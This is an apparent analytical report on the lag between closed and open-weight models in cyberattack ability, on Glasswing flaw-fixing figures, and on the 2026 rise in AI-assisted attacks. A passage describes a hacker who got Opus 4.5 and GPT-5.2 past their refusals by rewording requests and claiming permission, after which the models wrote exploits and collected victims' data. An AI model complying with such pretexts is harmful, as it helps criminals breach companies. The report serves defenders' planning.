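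In Z.ai's published results, Kimi K3 scored within a point of GLM-5.3 on two coding tests, Terminal Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE, but far below it on ExploitBench. Coding skill may be necessary for building exploits, but it is evidently not enough.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many tasks to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This avoids much of the trial and error of finding good solutions. It can also help reinforcement learning get started, because a model that never solves a task gets no reward to learn from.

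In June 2026, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked for comment (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, also thinks Z.ai relied heavily on distilling Claude. The model often identifies itself as Claude and writes in a similar voice.

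This evidence is suggestive but circumstantial. Text written by Claude is common online, so a model could pick up Claude's name and style without organised copying. Even if Z.ai did distil Claude, these signs don't show how much of GLM-5.2's hacking ability came from it. GPT-5.5 had come out only in April, which left little time to build on its outputs.

Distillation may also make the lag look shorter than it is. Mowshowitz argues that distilled models do well on benchmarks and common tasks but generalise poorly to unusual ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was weaker than Opus 4.6 on a private software test, which fits this argument, although tuning a model to public tests would produce the same pattern.

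The White House took a similar position in a memorandum of April 23, 2026, writing that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true. His counterexample is the hacking ability of GLM-5.1. Z.ai allegedly distilled the model from Opus 4.6, but it beat Opus 4.6 on many public benchmarks.

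GLM-5.3 is harder to explain as a copy. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and when Fable 5 blocks a cyber request, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. An ordinary customer trying to copy Anthropic's best exploit writing would have collected mostly Opus 4.8's answers, yet GLM-5.3 did much better than Opus 4.8 in the Japanese test. Z.ai could have learned from other closed models or found a way around the restrictions, but much of this ability probably came from its own training.

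Closed developers have also started to defend directly against distillation. Anthropic's Fable 5 has a filter that passes requests suspected of distillation to Opus 4.8. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Anthropic at first did this without notifying users, but apologised and made the switch visible after researchers objected. If such filters work, a developer that depends on distillation will fall further behind, while one that can create its own training tasks will be less affected.

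### Computing power

Open-weight developers have far less computing power than frontier companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. OpenAI spent even more. US export controls also limit which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy.

A developer with less computing power can run fewer experiments, so it is less likely to discover a new method first. But its progress doesn't fall in proportion to its spending, because once it knows that another developer's method works, it can skip many of the failed experiments that led to it. A shortage of computing power therefore probably does more to keep open-weight developers from taking the lead than to keep them from following a few months behind.

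Money could also become a limit. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, who called Z.ai's finances "completely unsustainable" and expected its losses to grow as customers used more AI agents. A company in that position might slow its training or stop releasing the weights of its best models.

### Release decisions

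Z.ai had a finished model on August 14 but held back the weights for about two weeks while it ran safety tests and gave vetted security partners early access. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were out.

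Closed developers make similar choices. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. The first publicly available model of at least that ability was Fable 5, which came out on June 9 with its filters on. The time GLM-5.3 took to come close to Mythos Preview at building browser exploits therefore depends on which release dates we compare:

| Count from | Count to | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for selected partners, April 7 | GLM-5.3 announced, August 14 | 4.2 months |
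| Mythos Preview for selected partners, April 7 | GLM-5.3 weights due, about August 28 | 4.7 months |
| Fable 5 for the public, June 9 | GLM-5.3 weights due, about August 28 | 2.6 months |

All three rows use GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model, so the results differ only because of the choice of releases. The second row is the most useful for a planner who starts from a closed model's test results, because it runs from the first model known to have the ability to the point where nobody can control the ability anymore. For a criminal who couldn't get past Anthropic's filters, there may have been no delay, since GLM-5.3 may have been the first model to offer the ability in usable form.

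A developer can also weaken a particular skill before release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A lag that grows for this reason could shrink again as soon as another developer releases a model with that skill intact.

Some commentators doubt that restricting closed models still helps. An article in Lawfare agrees with the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that governments can no longer limit AI's offensive abilities to benign users. This is less true of Mythos 5's abilities than of GLM-5.3's, since Mythos 5 completed almost twice as many attack-development tasks in six hours.

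### How far Mythos Preview was above the trend

In an analysis published on June 11, Epoch AI measured April's jump in closed models' hacking ability. It compared Mythos Preview's score on its cyber index with the straight-line trend that leading models had followed since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

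At the old pace, closed models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, with an interval of July 2026 to May 2027. The analysis is therefore good evidence of a jump but gives only a rough idea of its size.

The jump was in building exploits, and much of it showed up on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, Anthropic's smart-contract test and AISI's cyber ranges. Epoch AI was less sure that models had made a similar jump in finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, as Anthropic's partners began using Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

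The code library curl is a small test of this, because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. If closed models improved less at finding flaws than at exploiting them, open-weight models had less to catch up on.

The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* disputes that there was a jump. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. Mythos Preview scored 93%, which the Forum considers only slightly above the forecast. But a few points can be a large difference near the top of a scale: the odds of success are 13.3 to 1 at 93%, about twice the 6.7 to 1 at 87%. A coding test would also not show a jump limited to exploits.

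A simple calculation shows why AISI warned that its lag does not predict whether open-weight models will replicate the April jumps. Suppose that open-weight models trailed the old trend by 4 to 7 months and kept to that pace. They would first have to make up this lag and then the 7 months by which Mythos Preview was ahead:

4 to 7 months + 7 months = 11 to 14 months after April 7, or March to June 2027

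GLM-5.3 came close on ExploitBench in less than five months. For that skill, open-weight models made a jump of their own.

### Forecasts and outcomes

In April 2026, Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor estimated in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would match Mythos in "something like six months". Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and writes *Import AI*, predicted that open-source models from China would have Mythos's abilities within a year and a half.

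In June, Clinton put the lag at 7 to 10 months. According to Converge Digest, Anthropic thought the same at the time, which is longer than AISI estimated a month later. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, predicted that his company would probably have an open-source rival to Fable by the end of the year.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamos | April 2026 | about 6 months | October 2026 |
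| Clark | April 2026 | within 18 months | by October 2027 |
| Clinton | June 2026 | 7 to 10 months | late January to late April 2027 |
| Tang | June 2026 | a rival to Fable this year | by the end of December 2026 |

GLM-5.3's weights came out about two months after Clinton's talk. Whether that proves his forecast wrong depends on the skill. GLM-5.3 came close enough to Mythos Preview at building browser exploits to count as a match. For that skill, even the earliest date in Clinton's range was five months too late, and Stamos's forecast was the closest.

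GLM-5.3 does not clearly match Mythos Preview at complete attacks. It failed most of Irregular's multi-stage attacks, while Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's cyber ranges. Clinton's forecast range does not begin until late January 2027, so he could still be right about this ability. Epoch AI's estimate from its cyber index is compatible with GLM-5.3 being a match or not.

Clinton's forecast was reasonable when he made it. It overlaps with the March-to-June range that a steady pace would imply. He could not easily have known how much Z.ai would gain from two months of post-training.

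Tang set a higher standard, since Fable 5 is stronger than Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz said he would bet against Z.ai matching it by the end of 2026. Another company's open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, already seems to match Fable 5 in general ability. By Raschka's figures, no closed model had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score before September, so Fable 5, which came out in June, must have scored lower. In hacking, GLM-5.3 was far behind Mythos 5 in August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is an unlikely match because Moonshot chose to weaken it.

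People also underestimated how fast closed competitors would follow. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) gave a range of 6 to 18 months for other companies to release similar models. By mid-August, about four months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 76.5% on ExploitBench, almost level with Mythos 5. OpenAI's quick progress also gave open-weight developers reason to expect that they could catch up, since an ability that depended on one company's secret method would have been harder for others to match.

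### Where the lag may go next

**The case for a shrinking lag** has the best supporting measurements, since AISI found a shorter lag in mid-2026 than in 2025. Post-training can now add a lot of hacking ability quickly, and AI agents can build the practice tasks. Some American developers have slowed their releases over security risks, Axios reports, while Chinese companies have trained their models to improve at cyber tasks. But AISI's second measurement covers only two models, and GLM-5.3's sudden improvement could be hard to repeat on the same base model.

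**The case for a stable lag** is that developers copy each other's methods. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle that has repeated in each era of language models, first with larger models, then reasoning and now agents. A leading lab finds a new method and moves ahead, then others work out what it did, copy it and close the gap until the next advance. On this view, the lag rises and falls around a fairly steady average, so a short lag one year is little reason to expect a shorter one the next. Epoch AI's estimates for general ability, 3 months in 2025 and 4 months in 2026, fit this pattern.

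**The case for a widening lag** is mostly about the future. Closed developers have more computing power, and they can use their strongest models to speed up their research before anyone else has access to them. Open-weight developers also benefit from AI assistance, as Z.ai's use of agents to build training tasks shows, but they have to work with weaker models.

A widening lag of this kind would be slow to appear in the data. Suppose open-weight models are 6 months behind, and closed developers double their pace today while open-weight developers keep theirs. For the next 6 months, open-weight models will be matching closed models from before the change, so the look-back lag will stay at 6 months. After that, it will grow by half a month every month.

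The catch-up time changes as soon as closed models speed up. If they first show an ability 4 months after the speed-up, they have made as much progress as they would have made in 8 months at the old pace. Open-weight models, still moving at the old pace, need those 8 months plus the 6 they were already behind. They reach the ability 14 months after the speed-up, 10 months after closed models did. The longer catch-up time can't be measured until then, so a lag that looked steady in October 2026 is weak evidence against a speed-up that began that summer.

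Governments could also lengthen the lag by limiting open releases. In August, the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open-source models. Because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, policy in Beijing probably matters more. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* interprets a speech by Xi Jinping as strong support for keeping models open. An American rule could keep businesses from using Chinese models, but criminals could still download them.

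## What happened before and after capable weights were released

By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August 2026, open-source developers had fixed 421 of more than 26,000 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found in their software. AI-assisted attacks rose that autumn. The ones investigators described exploited familiar weaknesses, and public reports rarely show whether the attackers used an open-weight model. The period from April to December 2026 is therefore better evidence of how defenders use a head start than of how much harm open weights cause.

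### The head start

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that build or maintain widely used software, through Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the aim was to let them find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors.

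By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total. In the clearest single result, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Even so, GLM-5.3 later built working attacks on all six Firefox versions that Epoch AI tested that autumn.

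More is known about open-source software, because Anthropic scanned over 1,000 projects itself and published the results. By May 22, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws with those ratings. They found that 91% were real and confirmed the high or critical rating for 62%.

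Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Someone had to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report, and then the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, had to design and release a fix. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity, and maintainers had fixed 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

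The security expert Bruce Schneier distrusted these figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he objected that almost none of the flaws had a fix and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's results suggest that it was better, but they aren't conclusive because Mozilla may have put more effort into the later search.

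Anthropic has since made its claims easier to check. It publishes a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding and reveals the details once the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then confirm that Anthropic did not change the finding after publishing the fingerprint.

### What defenders had fixed by late August

The count of fixed flaws closest in time to the release of GLM-5.3's weights comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity, who examined the ledger for the security company VulnCheck, apparently used an update from August 26, about two days before the weights were due. Anthropic's summary page gave 421 fixed flaws, but he could find only 202 in the ledger and could not explain the difference.

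The table combines his figures with the May totals from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and the November totals from Anthropic (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Flaws fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| About August 26 | about 2,500 | 202 to 421 | 8% to 17% |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

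The backlog of reported flaws with no known fix grew from about 1,500 on May 22 to about 4,460 on November 2, even though the share of reported flaws with a fix rose. By Anthropic's totals, maintainers fixed about 24 flaws a week between May and August and about 21 a week between August and November. At the later pace, the November backlog would take about four years to clear.

That calculation probably makes the situation look worse than it is. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic relies on its own scans to notice those fixes. The most dangerous flaws may also have been among the first fixed.

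Severity is also uncertain. Garrity found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. An unfixed flaw may therefore be less dangerous than Anthropic's early announcements suggested.

Even a fixed flaw can remain open to attack. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as fixed when the project has added a patch to its code, but warns that users may not have installed it. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, and each device needs the repaired version. No published count shows how many Glasswing fixes had reached users by late August.

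Most defenders also had little time with the best model. Anthropic began letting enterprise customers scan their code with Mythos 5 on August 21, about a week before GLM-5.3's weights were due, whereas the Glasswing partners had had nearly five months. Also on August 21, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

The head start therefore helped large companies that could repair and distribute their own software much more than it helped volunteer projects. Anthropic kept the details of unfixed flaws private, so an attacker with GLM-5.3 would not have had a list of thousands of targets and would have had to find the flaws again. Others can find the same flaws independently, though. Garrity found 18 cases in which someone had fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it.

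### The attacks of autumn 2026

The first weeks after the release were fairly quiet. On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued record numbers of fixes over the summer but that attacks had not risen comparably. On November 3, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found.

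Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that let a model plan and carry out the steps of an attack. Their makers intended them for authorised security tests. The most prominent was Artex, which attackers reportedly used to break into the European Commission's systems in October. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

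The NCSC's two statements probably describe different things, which would explain why they seem to conflict. The early November statement compares exploitation with the surge in newly discovered flaws. The later one counts AI-assisted attacks, whatever weakness they exploited. The NCSC said none of those weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

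Other countries reported increases too. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate therefore rose at least sevenfold. On December 5, according to Newsweek, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

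Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that private security companies were tracking the same trend. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, reports that some were turning away new clients because they lacked the staff to handle the rise in attacks, though others in the industry disagreed that security companies were struggling to keep up.

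So many critical flaws were also announced in October that people began to call it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, gives PHP2Shell and a flaw in the programming platform GitLab as examples. The number of announcements doesn't measure the number of attacks. Defenders were also using AI to search for flaws, and the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand in October. A wave of announcements can therefore be a sign that defenders are making progress, although attackers can also learn from each one where to look.

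The evidence about which models the attackers used is much thinner:

| Event | What is documented about the models |
|---|---|
| Rise in attacks seen by the NCSC | Cheap open models and illegal resale of access to closed ones, with no figures for either |
| European Commission breach | Reported use of Artex, which is attack software and not a model |
| Japan's 830 breach reports | Suspected use of AI in many cases, but no particular kind of model |
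| FBI warning of December 5 | AI-enabled campaigns, but no particular kind of model |
| Flaws announced in October | Neither open models nor resold access |

Only the NCSC's account directly links open models to the rise, and it mentions them together with illegal resellers. The published information does not show whether the attacks would have been nearly as common or much rarer if attackers had only had access to closed models through resellers.

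### Why the figures cannot isolate the effect of open weights

Investigators struggle to trace attacks to particular models. A framework such as Artex makes this harder because a victim's logs may show a rapid series of automated steps but not which model was used. The best evidence comes from the attackers' own computers, which investigators rarely obtain.

Timing is also weak evidence of what caused a change in attacks. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in late July, Z.ai released GLM-5.3's in late August, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September. Attack frameworks were spreading and improving over the same months. If attacks had doubled between August and October, several of these changes could have contributed, and there was no comparable country without them to serve as a control.

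The number of reports can also change when the number of attacks does not. After months of warnings, companies may look harder for intruders and report more of what they find. A single breach at a shared supplier can produce reports from many of its customers. Japan's increase is too large to dismiss for these reasons alone, but the number of separate attacks may have grown much less than the number of reports.

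Investigators also see some attacks more easily than others. The NCSC found that the current frameworks make a lot of noise on a network, so they are easy to detect. A careful attacker who used an open-weight model to find one unknown flaw and exploited it quietly might not appear in the data for months. The record is therefore much stronger evidence of an increase in crude automated attacks than of no increase in sophisticated ones.

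### How quickly criminals adopted the models

Adoption time is the time between the release of capable weights and their regular use by criminals. If GLM-5.3 had caused the rise that the NCSC dates from September, criminals would have adopted it within days or weeks. But attacks on familiar weaknesses did not require GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2, released on June 16, was already similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. If it caused the rise, adoption took roughly two and a half to three and a half months. Both estimates assume that open-weight models caused the rise, which nobody has shown.

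The record shows no clear start of regular criminal use of GLM-5.3's most important new skill, writing exploits for browsers and similar software. On November 24, about 88 days after the weights were due, the NCSC still reported no new weaknesses among those that attackers were exploiting. The adoption time for this skill is therefore censored, like the catch-up time for an ability that no open-weight model has matched. It may be longer than three months, or criminals may already be using the skill regularly in attacks that nobody has detected.

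Hardware requirements could slow adoption. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe estimates that an attacker could run GLM-5.2 privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips. An organised group could obtain these, but a petty criminal probably couldn't and would have to rent the hardware or buy access to the model. Saxe expects criminals to start selling access to open-weight models they host, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. The resellers described by the NCSC show that criminals will pay for access to a model, but they sell access to closed models, so they don't confirm his prediction.

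Many criminals used closed models rather than wait for open weights. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a case in which OALABS Research, a group that analyses malware, obtained the working files of a young man in Ethiopia who had used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. He had carelessly edited his CV on the computer he used to launch the attacks.

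His prompts were often vague, and Claude filled in the rest by researching the victims' exposed services, identifying possible flaws, writing exploits and collecting data. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he got the model to continue by rewording the request and stressing that he had permission to test the system.

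Both models came out in late 2025 and OALABS published its report in June 2026, so he adopted them within about seven months of release, and possibly much sooner. A lag between closed and open-weight models offers no protection against someone like him, because the closed models' safeguards barely slowed him down.

Anthropic's data on 832 banned accounts suggest that he was not an exception. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) found that 80% of these users had misused Claude Code. The share Anthropic rated medium risk or higher grew from 33% in the first half of the year it studied to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

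Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About 69% of the 832 had used a model to develop malware or other tools, while only 54 (about 6%) had used one to move between machines inside a victim's network. This use predates open-weight models that could complete multi-stage attacks, and the spread of frameworks such as Artex suggests that criminals have since begun to delegate more of the later steps to models.

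The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid being watched. If so, Anthropic's records would show fast adoption by careless criminals but omit the careful ones, who gain the most from open weights.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He thought there would have been more security incidents, but as an acceleration of what was already happening. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered equal to Mythos in the relevant abilities. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he saw little public sign that much had changed.

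GLM-5.3's release is a useful but imperfect guide to what would have happened if Mythos Preview's weights had been released by accident in April. Defenders had worked with Mythos Preview for nearly five months before GLM-5.3 arrived, but an accidental release in April would have given them no time. Mozilla would have had to find and fix its 271 flaws while attackers searched for them with the same model. GLM-5.3 also matched Mythos Preview only at building certain exploits, and it still failed most of Irregular's multi-stage attacks. An open-weight Mythos Preview could therefore have caused more harm than GLM-5.3, even if GLM-5.3 caused none.

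A month was also too short a test. The NCSC did not report the rise since September until late November, after Lambert had made his argument. Investigators need time to find a breach and work out how it happened, so even if October had been quiet, that would have been weak evidence.

On October 30, after the wave of critical flaws, Lambert largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive change in how the software industry works. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability but not catastrophe.

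The people Lambert criticized had used much stronger language. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it warned that if such abilities spread, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Zvi Mowshowitz expected this to give attackers previously unknown exploits for essentially all software.

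By early December, the public record showed no disaster of that kind. However, a warning that something "could be severe" is nearly impossible to disprove because it sets no date or threshold. Anthropic's more specific warnings are easier to test. In May, it wrote that a similar model without safeguards would make it far cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. The NCSC found that cheap open models and illegal resellers had lowered attackers' costs, which partly supports this warning but doesn't show how much of the change came from open weights.

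In a later post on expanding Glasswing, Anthropic warned that attacks could become much more frequent and take much less predictable forms. Attacks did increase, but the ones the NCSC described were ordinary attacks carried out faster and more persistently. The record also shows no sign yet of the flood of unknown exploits that Mowshowitz expected.

Lambert's word "acceleration" fits this pattern fairly well. It would fit less well if separate attacks in Japan had really become seven times as common within half a year, because such an increase can overwhelm the people who respond to breaches even when every attack is familiar. The two sides disagree partly about how much harm many ordinary attacks would do, and counting incidents cannot settle that part of the disagreement.

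### Did it make sense to restrict the best models?

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, thought the debate had focused on the wrong model. Writing shortly after GLM-5.2 came out, he argued that attackers had previously faced a dilemma because closed models were useful, but their developers logged everything, so discovery could expose an attacker's methods and targets. GLM-5.2, he said, could work independently for long periods on a private machine, unmonitored.

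He relied on reports that GLM-5.2 matched or nearly matched GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but those reports overstated its hacking ability. CAISI placed it level with Opus 4.6, and it solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attacks. It did better in a test from the consulting firm Booz Allen, in which a model has to gain full administrative control of a simulated Windows network. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) reads the test's charts as showing that Mythos and GPT-6 Astra gained control reliably, while GLM-5.2 was one of three models that did so occasionally.

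Saxe expected attackers to automate their work on a large scale before the end of the year. The NCSC's account of the autumn supports him, but it does not show that GLM-5.2 was the cause. The evidence for his dilemma is mixed. Logging did not deter the hacker in Ethiopia or most of the people behind the 832 banned accounts. It may have deterred more careful attackers, in which case open weights helped skilled groups more than the low-resource criminals who were already using closed models.

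Saxe also objected that defenders could not use Mythos while attackers could download GLM-5.2. When he wrote, Anthropic had suspended Mythos 5 because of US export controls. Wider access would probably not have helped open-source projects much, because people could not check and fix flaws as fast as the model found them. By November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them.

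In the three weeks after Anthropic released its scanning tool Claude Security, customers used Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic's open-source programme had led to 97 fixes over a longer period. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to fix their own code directly. This supports Saxe's case for giving more defenders AI tools, but it is weaker support for giving everyone Mythos, because the customers used a model that was already on general sale.

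In June, Tom Uren argued that the debate over restricting Mythos was moot because routine hacking no longer required a frontier model. He said the hacker in Ethiopia could have automated the same work with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on local hardware. Nobody has tested that claim about Qwen, but his broader point about routine hacking has held up well, since the autumn's attacks used familiar weaknesses.

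Uren's conclusion was premature for advanced exploits. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model when he wrote, was still far behind Mythos Preview at building them. The restriction would remain useful for about two more months, and some defenders were using that time. Uren also took the failure of Opus 4.5's and GPT-5.2's safeguards as a sign that strict ones would achieve little. This was reasonable, since a criminal and a legitimate tester can make the same request. But Fable 5's filters block much of this work for both, so they hinder criminals more effectively but also hinder defenders more.

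In September, Adrian Sanabria, who writes for security professionals, offered a simpler explanation for the quiet first weeks. He said that opportunistic attackers rarely need a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, because they still make plenty of money from flaws that are years old. He had seen no increase in the use of zero-days. The NCSC agreed with him two months later, which makes his claim the best supported in the dispute.

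If he is right that attackers are choosing easier options, the calm over new exploits is little evidence of whether they could use AI to produce them. Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once a model can carry out a whole attack cheaply and reliably. They may also turn to newer flaws if defenders close the old ones.

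## Setting the date by which a closed-model finding applies to everyone

A planner can estimate when a finding about a closed model will apply to everyone by adding the time open-weight models need to match that model and the time criminals need to start using them. In April 2026, published estimates would have put the arrival of an open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview between July 2026 and October 2027. GLM-5.3, which came close to it at building exploits, was released in late August. Because the estimates vary so widely, the date depends mostly on which catch-up time the planner chooses and how cautious they decide to be.

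### The calculation

The relevance date is when defenders should expect criminals to be using a capability that no developer controls:

relevance date = date a closed model first showed the capability + catch-up time + adoption time

Defenders also need time to prepare, so they have to begin earlier:

latest start for defence = relevance date − defence time

Suppose a closed model first shows an ability on March 1, open-weight models take five months to match it, and criminals take another month to adopt them. The relevance date is then September 1, so an organisation that needs four months to protect itself has to start by May 1.

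Adoption time is the hardest term to estimate, because the record so far shows no clear start of regular criminal use of the newest skills. Zero is the safer default for an organisation that one capable attacker could ruin. Someone who cares about the number of attacks, such as an insurer, could reasonably add a few months. But criminals who already have the software to run a model may need little time, since they can switch to a better model. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents at work in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, which took place before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

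Findings are often published late, and the delay uses up part of the catch-up time. With an adoption time of zero:

planning horizon = catch-up time − time since the closed model first showed the capability

If a report appears two months after the closed model's release and open-weight models take 4 to 7 months from that release to catch up, 2 to 5 months remain before the finding applies to everyone. If an open-weight model already passes the threshold in the report, the finding applies to everyone now.

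The results of RAND's retest of its hacking challenges probably already applied to everyone on the day they appeared. GLM-5.2's weights had come out nine days earlier, and AISI and CAISI later found that model comparable to Opus 4.6, the stronger of the two models RAND used. Neither institute used RAND's challenges, so GLM-5.2 would probably match Opus 4.6 on them, but this isn't certain. The institutes' results came out in July, so a reader in June could have found out only by running GLM-5.2 on the challenges.

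Some defences take longer to put in place than any plausible catch-up time. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of Project Glasswing that defending the world's cyber infrastructure "might take years" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*). If a hospital needs twelve months to replace its old systems and open-weight models take five months to catch up, the hospital has to start at least seven months before a closed model shows the ability. Work that slow has to begin on a forecast of what closed models will be able to do, because waiting for a finding would leave too little time to finish.

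Attackers can adjust faster than defenders. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI told TechCrunch that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

### Choosing the catch-up time

The catch-up time should come from tests on the same kind of task that the finding covers. Evidence from 2026 suggests starting with about four to five months for self-contained skills and browser exploits, and seven to eight months for complete attacks on a network.

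The tasks that a headline groups under "hacking ability" can have very different dates. In June, Axios reported that the companies Graphistry and Semgrep had found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding flaws. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) cautions that these tests support only a narrow claim about assisting security analysts, and don't show that the model matches Mythos at building exploits or finding unknown flaws on its own. A planner could therefore have set the horizon to zero in June for help with finding flaws, while the horizon for advanced exploits still had about two months left.

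The starting date can also differ between skills. Mythos Preview became known on April 7. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that on May 13 AISI described a newer version, which was the first model to complete the cyber range "Cooling Tower". The count for attacks of that difficulty therefore begins in May.

The date also depends on the effort spent in the test. A larger token budget can lengthen the tasks a model completes as much as months of progress do, as The Decoder showed with GPT-5.3 Codex. So if a closed model achieved a result on a small budget, an attacker with an open-weight model and a larger budget may repeat it earlier than the usual lag suggests. If the result took a large team and many failed runs, attackers with little money may repeat it later. The finding should therefore state the token budget, the number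 of attempts and the amount of human help.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes a session in which an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that read files from a visitor's computer. An attacker could put in that much effort, so there is no reason to add months to the date for it.

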